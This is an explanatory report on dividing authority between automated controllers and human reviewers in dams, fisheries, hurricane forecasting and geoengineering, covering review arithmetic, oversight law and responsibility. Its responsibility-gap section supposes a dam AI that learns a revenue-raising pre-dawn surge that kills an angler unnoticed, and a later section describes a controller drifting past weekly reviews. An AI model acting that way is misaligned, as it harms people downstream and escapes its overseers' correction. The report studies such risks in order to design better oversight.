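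The controller had to hold three quantities at their 2020 levels for the rest of the century, while greenhouse gas emissions stayed very high. These were the global average temperature, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. It could inject sulphur dioxide at four latitudes, 15 and 30 degrees north and south. After each simulated year, it compared the temperatures with their targets and corrected the next year's injections. With a single target, the calculation looks like this:

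injection = planned amount + *a* × (this year's error) + *b* × (sum of all errors so far)

Suppose the planned amount is 10 million tonnes, *a* is 5 and *b* is 3. If the planet is 0.2°C too warm in the first year, the next injection is 10 + 1 + 0.6, or 11.6 million tonnes. If it is then 0.1°C too warm, the next is 10 + 0.5 + 0.9, or 11.4 million. Once the temperature returns to its target, the sum of past errors still adds 0.9 million tonnes. The controller uses no machine learning. Engineers have used this type of feedback for a century in systems as different as ships and ovens.

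In the simulations, the controller kept the global average temperature close to its 2020 level, although emissions would otherwise have warmed the planet by several degrees. The injections had to grow decade after decade, until each year's release was larger than that of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Rainfall still changed because the controller had no target for it.

These are model studies, and feedback can hide a model's mistakes. If a tonne of sulphur dioxide cooled the real planet less than expected, the controller would inject more, and the temperature would still reach its target. Any side effects on rain or the ozone layer would grow, and the controller would not adjust for them. A single year's temperature also reflects El Niño and other natural variation, so a yearly correction would partly respond to noise.

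There is also no old controller to fall back on. If the injections stopped suddenly, much of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two. An operating limit like those in data centres, which shut the system down after a fault, could therefore cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

Researchers chose the controller's targets. The Large Ensemble aimed for the temperatures of 2020, and a later set of simulations aimed for 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Outside simulations, governments would have to agree on a temperature target, whether to add targets for rainfall, and which places' rainfall to count. A country that had suffered a drought would have good reason to demand a different target, even if the controller had met the agreed one exactly.

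## Whether human review improves decisions

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person. A duty engineer approves flood releases, ecologists check doubtful bat calls, and tuna scientists can advise setting the catch formula aside. Reviewers make decisions more accurate only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce, and in many experiments they have not done so.

### The arithmetic of an override

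Suppose a river authority's software recommends whether to open a gate, and 90 per cent of its recommendations are right. An engineer reviews them all, correcting 40 per cent of the wrong ones but overturning 15 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 decisions, the engineer corrects 40 errors and introduces 135, which cuts accuracy from 90 to 80.5 per cent. An engineer who corrected the same 40 errors but overturned only 2 per cent of the right recommendations would raise accuracy to 92.2 per cent.

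In general, review improves accuracy if

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *h*

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *h* is the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. With *p* at 90 per cent and *c* at 40 per cent, review does harm once *h* passes 4.4 per cent. If a new version of the software is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 0.4 per cent. An agency that upgrades its software but keeps a reviewer with the same habits can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one.

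Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, which they rarely are. If correcting an error saves *K* on average and a mistaken override costs *L*, review is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *K* > *p* × *h* × *L*

An engineer who spoils 135 decisions and corrects 40 still reduces total losses if the average correction saves more than about 3.4 times what the average mistaken override loses. Suppose opening a gate needlessly wastes $10,000 of stored water, while wrongly keeping it shut causes $100,000 of flood damage. If all 40 corrections prevent floods and all 135 mistaken overrides waste water, the engineer saves $4 million and wastes $1.35 million. But if 30 of the 135 keep a gate shut that should have opened, the mistaken overrides cost $4.05 million, which is more than the corrections save. An agency therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes its reviewers make as well as how many.

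The effect of review also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose the software marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these include 80 of the 100 errors. The engineer with the poor record now reviews only those 200, correcting 32 of the 80 wrong ones and spoiling 18 of the 120 right ones. Accuracy rises to 91.4 per cent, although the engineer is no more skilled and does a fifth of the work. The British Bat Survey sends its experts uncertain calls for much the same reason. The method depends on the software marking the recommendations that are likely to be wrong, and nobody reviews the 20 errors it left unmarked. Checking a random sample of the unmarked recommendations would show whether such errors were increasing.

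### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They published their plan in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and gave 370 results. To compare results across tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

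| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
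| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as an engineer does when approving a gate setting.

One research team used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent, which means they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the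 AI.

If that is right, review will tend to become less useful as AI improves. Agencies should probably not expect much from having an official approve a choice that software makes better than people do, such as a gate setting in a fast storm. Having people and software each contribute parts of a seasonal river plan looks more promising.

The experiments varied so much that their averages cannot predict how one control room will perform. Many took place online or in laboratories, some with paid crowdworkers who had no experience of the task, and most tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed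 a comparison with AI alone, the combination did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35, and more capable AI had not closed this gap.

The earlier analysis found no overall benefit from having the AI explain itself, but in the newer one people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The newer analysis also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only 3 of the experiments in the earlier analysis had tested a fixed division of this kind. These are associations, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Still, they support giving the engineer a separate job, such as checking whether anyone is working downstream, over having the engineer recheck the software's calculations.

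### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Hour-long experiments cannot show how five years of reviewing affects a reviewer. Designers who automate an industrial plant usually leave an operator to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this gives the operator a harder job than before and fewer chances to learn how to do it.

Human review is difficult partly because people lose attention. Bainbridge cites studies from as early as 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The source therefore has to be monitored by an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

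Operators also lose skill without practice. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Yet operators take over when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find this out. A duty engineer woken by an alarm when a storm basin is 17 minutes from full doesn't have time to do the same.

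A good controller can even hide a fault. If a pump is slowly wearing out, the controller may run it faster to keep the water level constant. The engineer's screen shows a normal level until the pump reaches full speed, and then the level rises quickly. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual adjustments and to fail obviously. In this case, the engineer would need an alarm on the pump's speed as well as on the water level.

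Her most serious objection is that the operator may be unable to check the decisions at all. If the agency installed a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The tuna formula is simple enough for anyone to recalculate, but nobody could do the same for a controller that compares 100,000 possible settings every five minutes.

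Bainbridge reasoned from industrial plants and aircraft and did not measure how often these failures occur. She noted a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack this experience. Environmental agencies may face a similar problem. In *Situating AI in Environmental Science*, a discussion by professionals from universities, government, charities and business, Makhlouf, Leiker and colleagues worry that students will use AI to skip the work that would have taught them to judge its output. They cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin as emerging evidence that relying on automated systems can reduce understanding and skill retention. They also think AI can help students learn if they use it for feedback and practice instead of finished answers.

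### When the law relies on a reviewer

Many governments let officials use algorithms only if a person oversees the results. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

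Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone click a button. Officials with real discretion are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and examine the evidence less carefully. They may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Training and instructions to verify the output do not remove the bias.

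People also err in the other direction. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and Green cites evidence that this has increased detention and widened racial disparities. Algorithms can also shift officials' attention. In simulated cases, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. An engineer whose screen prominently displays flood risk might likewise give too little thought to protecting fish, even with full authority to do so.

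Green argues that the promise of human oversight makes flawed software seem safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. If an algorithm needs frequent correction or leaves out something essential, the agency should fix it or stop using it. Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

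Most of this evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory studies, where the software makes predictions about individual people. Not all of it is negative. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. River engineers may also have better evidence than judges, because a gauge soon shows whether the water rose. But Green's demand for evidence applies to river management as much as to courts. The duck regulators have already followed the advice to fix the rule, rewriting their pintail framework after overriding it two years in a row.

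### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasting is an unusually good field test of human review. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast of each storm's position and strength every six hours. Its forecasters combine the output of many computer models with their own judgement, and the centre later measures the errors in both the official forecasts and the models' forecasts. In 2025 the forecasters began using AI models in live forecasting, including one from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's model learned from past weather and storms, whereas most weather models solve the equations of atmospheric physics.

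*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with DeepMind's average forecast for the same storms and times. The table gives the average error in a storm's position in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

| Forecast length | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
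|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's error was 18 per cent smaller than the official one at three days in the Atlantic, and 27 per cent smaller at four days in the eastern Pacific. The human forecasters did slightly better at five days in the Atlantic, but that result rests on only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. For wind speed, DeepMind's error and the official one were within 1.5 knots of each other in the Atlantic, and the official forecasts were better at every range in the eastern Pacific, by 0.7 to 2.7 knots.

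In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes the official forecast as more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The National Hurricane Center's own figures for storm tracks in 2025 contradict that. However, forecasters could not always get the AI model's output in time, and in its first season they had little reason to trust it over guidance they had used for years.

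Forecasters had more reason to rely on DeepMind's model in 2026, but its track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures from a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones, and its forecasts of strength were about as good. The Atlantic figures include only weaker storms, because the year's only Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, formed in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that conventional models first projected that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The NHC's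 blended forecast was better on the storm's strength.

Official forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because a county cannot start and cancel an evacuation each time a model moves a predicted landfall and then moves it back six hours later. If a model shifts the landfall 80 miles east, a forecaster might move the official position 40 miles and wait for the next run. The official forecast is then 40 miles off for a few hours if the shift was real, but avoids the full 80-mile error if it was noise. According to Lowry, DeepMind's track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, were much lower than the NHC's, but its forecasts jumped around far more at first.

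Software could do this smoothing too, and it can already do some of the forecasters' other work. Forecasters know, for instance, that the European weather centre's AI model predicts tracks well but badly underestimates storm strength, and they can correct for this. A program called HCCA makes similar corrections automatically. It weights models by past performance and adjusts for their biases, and it was the best guide to storm strength in the 2026 figures. People still had an advantage in the most dangerous cases. Cangialosi and colleagues looked at storms from 2023 to 2025 whose winds strengthened by at least 30 knots within a day. The official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models they were compared with, and scored better even after a penalty for false alarms.

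Forecasters also turn a track into wind and flood warnings that people can act on, and decide which new models to trust. Average track error does not measure how well they do either task. The hurricane record supports using DeepMind's track as the starting point and asking forecasters to depart from it only for a stated reason, but not sending the model's output straight to the public.

### Rivers, fires and fisheries

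Reviewers in resource management are harder to evaluate than hurricane forecasters because their decisions change the outcome. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on the forecast, so the National Hurricane Center can compare every forecast with what happened. If a fisheries minister rejects a recommended quota, nobody can observe how the fish stock would have changed under that quota.

Agencies can score their reviewers' forecasts fairly easily, but to score their actions they need a comparison. If a model predicts that a wildfire will miss a valley and the fire chief evacuates it anyway, the fire's path will show which of them was right. If the chief sends crews to cut a firebreak and the fire stays away, the model may have been right or the crews may have stopped the fire. A dam authority could not reasonably choose releases at random during a flood, but when the engineer and the software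 disagree and both releases are safe, it could choose between them at random and compare the results over several seasons, much as researchers alternated controllers in commercial buildings.

Fisheries have plenty of overrides to study. European Union ministers, for example, set many catch limits above scientific advice for years. But the ministers had interests in the outcome, so their overrides are not comparable to a forecaster improving on a model. The southern bluefin tuna commission describes no case in which its scientists overrode their formula, so there is no record from which to judge whether they would do it well.

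Such a record would need to show, for each decision, what the software recommended, what the official chose, why, and what the official expected to happen. The reason matters because an override can reflect a disagreement about facts or about priorities. If a minister raises a quota because he or she believes the survey missed part of the stock, later surveys can test that claim. A minister who raises it to keep a port in business may fully accept the scientists' estimate, but has put more weight on jobs this year than on fish in later years.

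### What a reviewer needs

Human review can't improve a decision unless the reviewer has enough time, even if the other conditions are met. National Hurricane Center forecasters have about three hours between the start of a forecast cycle and publication. At a storm basin that could overflow in minutes, the engineer's judgement is more useful for setting the limits beforehand. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a plant needed a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

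The reviewer also needs information that the software did not supply. An engineer who checks a recommended release against the software's own inflow forecast will approve it even when that forecast is wrong. A rain gauge, a call to a lock-keeper or a separate physical model could reveal the error. Hogsett values having both AI and physics-based models because they make different kinds of mistakes. Before seeing the recommendation, engineers could also write down the release they would choose, which would make it harder to defer to the software without noticing.

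Reviewers need more than a formal way to reject a recommendation if they are to have real authority to refuse. Someone who must justify every refusal to a manager, but never an approval, will soon learn to approve. Reviewers also need a workable alternative, such as the old seasonal schedule, because an engineer cannot sensibly reject a release with nothing to put in its place. Even real authority is not enough to ensure good decisions, since the judges Green describes had plenty of it and often used it badly.

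Reviewers can learn from feedback whether their overrides help. The NHC publishes its errors every year beside those of the models, so its forecasters can see where they improve on the models. Officials who set annual quotas for slow-growing fish might retire before learning whether an override was wise. Simulated seasons could provide some of the missing feedback, but officials would learn only about the simulated stock.

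Operators need practice to maintain their manual control skills. Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that seemed absurd, giving them simulator practice. Since no simulator can include unknown faults, she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies as well as drills. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least experience on the job. An agency that automates its gates to save on staff should therefore expect to spend some of the savings on training the remaining staff.

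The National Hurricane Center meets these conditions better than almost any resource agency could, yet its track forecasts were still less accurate than DeepMind's. These conditions make useful review possible, but an agency still has to measure whether review improves its decisions.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

The arithmetic above assumes that everyone agrees on what a right answer is. That holds for the position of a hurricane, but people may disagree about the right dam release. An engineer who "overturns a right answer" may be protecting something the objective left out, and an accuracy score would count that as a mistake.

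One reason to keep a person involved is to catch errors, but an agency should drop that reason if the record shows that review makes results worse. The other reason is legitimacy, meaning that someone must be able to answer for the decision, and this need does not weaken as software improves. Even an AI that predicted every storm's landfall perfectly would not settle whether a county should order 200,000 people to leave their homes, because that depends on how much disruption and danger the county is willing to accept.

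Human review can serve to catch errors or to make decisions legitimate, and the two purposes call for different arrangements. A reviewer meant to catch errors should see the doubtful cases and have independent evidence about them. A body meant to make decisions legitimate should set the objective and the limits, hear from the people who stand to lose from the decisions, and be able to change the rule. An engineer asked to approve hundreds of settings a night will probably do neither job, because they have too little time to find the errors and no authority over the objective.

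## Who is responsible and how authority can be divided

Suppose a program divides scarce water among 400 farms. Its plan would reduce total crop losses to $10 million, compared with $12 million under the water board's own plan, but one farmer would lose an orchard. The argument that a human body should still be the author of this decision runs as follows:

1. A public body that imposes a serious loss on someone owes that person reasons that he or she can examine.
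2. The person must be able to contest those reasons before somebody who has the power to change the decision.
3. Somebody must answer for the result, which means explaining it, admitting mistakes and facing consequences such as losing office.
4. A program cannot face consequences, however good its choices are.

Even if the program lowers the total loss, the farmer could still reasonably object that it used an old soil map, or that orchards should come before annual crops because trees take years to regrow.

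Supporters of automation can reply that a hearing is not worth $2 million in lost crops, but the board could hear the objections and then adopt the program's plan. The farmers would then get both the savings and someone to hold accountable. Savings and accountability conflict only when there is no time for a hearing, or when the board hears the objections and still picks a worse plan. People might reasonably accept losing some crops in order to govern themselves, but refuse to accept losing lives.

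A language model could also write the farmer a clear explanation, but the explanation might not describe how the program reached the result, and it would not commit anyone to anything. By contrast, if a board says that orchards come first, the next orchard owner can hold the board to that.

A board can still let a machine apply its rules, provided that people can appeal when a rule treats their case badly.

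### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could foresee what it would do and could control it. When a valve fails, the maker is responsible if it was faulty, and the operator if it was misused. But a machine that learns in use follows rules that neither the maker nor the operator wrote or could predict. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

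In a hypothetical case, an AI controls a dam to maximize hydropower revenue. It learns to release a short surge of water before dawn, when electricity prices rise, and one morning the surge sweeps away an angler. The developers never programmed the surge, and the operators noticed only that revenue had improved.

One objection is that institutions already answer for things they cannot predict, including their own employees. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), contractors building a mill owner's reservoir failed to block old mine shafts underneath it, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought something dangerous onto his land. English courts have since narrowed the rule, but its reasoning fits an agency that installs a dam controller it cannot predict. The agency has chosen to take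 a risk and can answer for that choice. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and requires courts to consider its ability to keep learning when they judge whether it was defective.

This objection works better for compensation than for blame. The angler's family can be paid without learning why the gate opened or who should have acted differently. The US government may not even have to pay, since the Flood Control Act of 1928 protects it from many claims for flood damage. If a controller slowly reduces a fish population, there may be no victim who can sue and no single decision to investigate.

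Much of the gap therefore comes from how people arrange responsibility, and they can narrow it before a controller starts work by naming who answers for its objective, its training, its limits and the decision to switch it off. Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but someone still has to decide who answers for it. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a pilot of Climate RADAR, a disaster-warning system. The pilot logged the time, model version and data sources behind every recommendation. City staff rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5, but they also asked who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation.

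### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" became a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
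- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

The dam controller fails the tracking condition if its owners care about anglers but nothing in its sensors or objective makes it respond to people in the river. It fails the tracing condition if neither the supplier's engineers nor the duty engineer understands both the software and the river. Giving the duty engineer an approval button would fix neither problem. An autonomous controller could meet both conditions if its designers had designed it to respond to the right reasons and a competent person had accepted responsibility for it.

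An agency can partly test tracking, for example by simulating anglers below the dam and checking whether the controller raises the flow more slowly. It is harder to decide whose reasons the controller should track. Meaningful human control requires a link between people and the machine, but it does not settle disputes among those people. If farmers want water in July and a fishing association wants it in September, a controller that responds to one group's reasons will neglect the other's.

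### Overseeing a rule that keeps learning

Chapman and colleagues ask whether anyone is at fault for a poor outcome when a rule comes from trial and error rather than from a model that somebody chose. When a duck forecast fails, officials can identify the population model behind it, but a neural network is harder to examine. A person who understood a controller last year may not understand it now if it has kept learning, and Chapman and colleagues also ask how anyone can meaningfully oversee a rule that changes while in use. They suggest that tools for explaining AI and experience from other safety-critical fields, such as nuclear fusion, might help, but they do not set out a procedure.

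Slow change is particularly easy to miss. If a controller lowers the river's summer flow by 1 per cent a week, after a year the flow is about 59 per cent of what it was (0.99⁵²). A reviewer who compares each version with the previous week's would approve every step because no single change looks alarming.

The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last one people formally approved. It could run both on the same test cases, including rare floods and droughts, and require fresh approval if their actions differ by more than a set amount. It should also keep every version, so that investigators can rerun the one in use when something went wrong. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (Sainte-Marie, Simmet and Terrier, 2026) points out that decisions become harder to reconstruct once people are no longer involved, especially when the system can give different outputs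 for the same input. For such a system, the agency would have to store the actual outputs as well.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the Act does not prohibit fully automatic operation. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, although Green's evidence suggests that awareness does not correct this tendency. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.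 Where relevant, the design should include limits that the system cannot override.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act and narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems meant solely for automation or better performance do not have a safety purpose.

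Software that opens gates to protect a town from flooding has a safety purpose. Software that times releases to earn more from electricity has no safety purpose, but it would still qualify if a malfunction could flood the town. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling a dangerous controller an efficiency tool. However, neither the purpose test nor the malfunction test mentions ecosystems. A controller that could dry out a spawning ground without endangering people or property would apparently not qualify, however much it harmed the fish. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They cover critical infrastructure and were open for public consultation until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

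Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in water, gas, heating and electricity supply, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

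Other systems that are already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. A private hydropower company could install a controller in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements if the same model had gone on sale before December 2027 and its design had not changed. A public authority using that controller would have to comply by August 2030.

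Under Article 43 of the 2024 text, a controller that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider defined and documented at the original one, because those changes do not count as a substantial modification. This gives developers a reason to state in advance how far a rule may change. But they have little detailed guidance on how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

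The Act does less for people who want to contest a decision about water. It gives people a right to an explanation when high-risk AI contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. However, the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows an exception for one category of systems, which the law firm Steptoe identifies as safety components in critical infrastructure, including water supply. Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the market regulator, but a farmer who wants to know why a safety controller cut off the water would have to rely on other law, such as a national duty on public bodies to give reasons.

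### What the US Interior Department has promised

The US Interior Department includes the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many western dams, and the Fish and Wildlife Service. *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*, written in 2025 by the Department's chief AI officer, McMaster, describes how the Department will follow White House rules on AI. Most of the plan covers future actions, and it encourages staff to move away from "risk-averse" approaches.

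The strictest commitments concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A decision-support program could qualify if managers base a flood release mainly on its recommendation, even though a person gives the order. As with the EU definition, harm to wildlife alone would not obviously count.

For high-impact AI, the Department promises testing and an impact assessment before use, trained operators, continued monitoring, and "meaningful human oversight, intervention, and accountability". The plan does not define "meaningful". Under the plan, the Department will specify which fail-safes are mandatory and when officials may waive them. It will also publish a summary and justification of every risk waiver, so an outsider could find out whether it had excused a dam controller from a requirement and ask why.

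Bureaus should also arrange human reviews at least once a year or after any major update. A controller that changes a little every day might never have a major update, so the yearly review would have to compare it with the version that people last approved.

### Two proposals for drawing the line

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four ways to combine AI and people in critical infrastructure:

- Full automation, within preset safety limits, for routine operation and for responses needed in milliseconds, such as balancing a power grid.
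- A human on the loop, who watches and can take over, for steady operation and maintenance.
- A human in the loop, who must approve an action first, for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure.
- A human in command, who sets goals, limits and the point at which AI must hand over, for crises and strategic choices.

They expect one organisation to use several of these arrangements at once and to switch between them. They would keep people in charge during crises because AI depends on past data and may behave unpredictably in new conditions, though they acknowledge that stress and too much information also make human judgement worse in a crisis. They do not compare results from the four arrangements, so their scheme can help organise the choice but is not evidence for a particular answer.

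The categories also overlap. A fully automatic gate works within preset limits, and people set those limits under human command, so both labels could describe the same dam. Flood gates are a harder case because the decision is urgent, which favours automation, but also dangerous, which favours human approval.

Lim gives Climate RADAR a more exact rule. The system may act alone only if its uncertainty and the potential harm are each below a set threshold and enough remains of its "safety budget", which limits how much it can do before someone checks it. Otherwise it sends the decision to a person, with the evidence. In one example, it may send its first messages to at most 20 per cent of the people at risk in the first two minutes, and must be able to withdraw a mistaken message within three minutes. An operator must approve citywide sirens and the opening of shelters.

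Requiring all three conditions prevents a program from taking a very dangerous action just because it is confident. But Lim calculates potential harm by multiplying the number of people exposed by the severity of the hazard. On an illustrative severity scale from 0 to 1, a minor flood affecting 2,000 people might score 2,000 × 0.1 = 200, and a severe one affecting 10,000 people would score 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000. With a threshold of 500, the system would warn people about the minor flood by itself but wait for a person before warning about the severe one, when a delay could kill the most people. The score measures the danger of the flood, but the decision to delegate depends on how much harm a wrong action or a delay would cause.

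Lim presents autonomous action as a plan for the future, and the tests so far concern advice to people. In a pilot and a study with 52 participants, the share who took the recommended protective action rose from 41.9 to 79.4 per cent. This result supports clearer warnings, but the tests did not examine when a system should act alone.

### When the criteria conflict

These proposals and the earlier cases suggest five criteria for dividing authority:

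| Criterion | Favours letting a machine act | Favours a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Less than a person needs to respond | Enough to consult people |
| Reversibility | Operators can undo a mistake | The harm is permanent |
| Recurrence | The decision is frequent, so errors soon show | The decision is rare |
| Monitoring | Sensors measure what matters | Important effects go unmeasured |
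| Aims | People have agreed on them | People disagree about them |

When all five point the same way, the choice is easy. The hardest conflict is between time and reversibility. Suppose a dam is filling quickly and its controller wants to open a spillway. A mistaken opening could drown people downstream, while a delay could let water pour over the dam and destroy it. Waiting for approval is worthwhile if

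*q* × *H* > *D*

where *q* is the chance that the reviewer prevents a harmful mistake, *H* is the harm that mistake would do, and *D* is the expected harm from the delay. If *q* is 1 per cent and *H* is $20 million, review is worth $200,000. If a 20-minute wait adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $500 million dam failure, the delay costs $500,000, and the controller should not wait. The sum leaves out good decisions that the reviewer might overturn, which would weaken the case for waiting further.

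The automatic opening can still be dangerous, so the agency should also reduce the harm from a mistake, for instance by sounding a siren and opening the gate in small steps. People can settle the hardest trade-off in advance by writing down the water level at which the gate must open. If opening the gate and waiting would both be intolerable, the agency needs a larger spillway or a lower reservoir level, because no division of authority will solve the problem.

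Judging each action by whether it can be reversed can also be misleading when small actions add up. Suppose a controller may release up to 5 per cent more water than its schedule allows. Operators could easily correct the excess on any one day, but if the schedule for a dry season is 80 million cubic metres, the controller could release an extra 4 million by the end, and nobody could put that water back. To limit this, the agency could use Lim's idea of a safety budget and let the controller exceed the schedule by a total of 200,000 cubic metres before it needs approval.

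When a decision recurs often but people disagree about its aims, as with annual catch limits, they can negotiate the rule and let a machine apply it. Rare emergencies are harder because the controller and its human supervisor both lack practice, so both need to be tested in simulations.

### One reservoir in a drought

In this invented example, a reservoir holds 60 million cubic metres of usable water at the start of a 120-day dry season. Forecasters expect inflow to add 30 million, net of evaporation, and the operating rules reserve 10 million for the next year, which leaves 80 million to release. Farms want 60 million, the city wants 20 million, and biologists want 20 million for fish, so the requests exceed the available water by 20 million.

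| Decision | Time available | Who decides | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate movements | Minutes | Controller, within limits | Water authority, with the supplier liable for faults |
| Weekly releases | Days | Engineer, with a program's proposal | Engineer and water authority |
| Seasonal allocation | Weeks | Public board, after hearings | Board members |
| Operating rules | Months or years | Board, under powers set by law | Board and the legislature |

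The controller adjusts the gates all day to keep the release at the rate already set for that week. It makes thousands of similar movements, and gauges show the results quickly. It must maintain a minimum flow and limit how fast the flow changes, to avoid stranding fish when the water falls or trapping people when it rises. If a gauge fails, the gate stays where it is and an alarm calls the engineer. The release then changes only slowly as the reservoir level changes, which gives the engineer time to respond.

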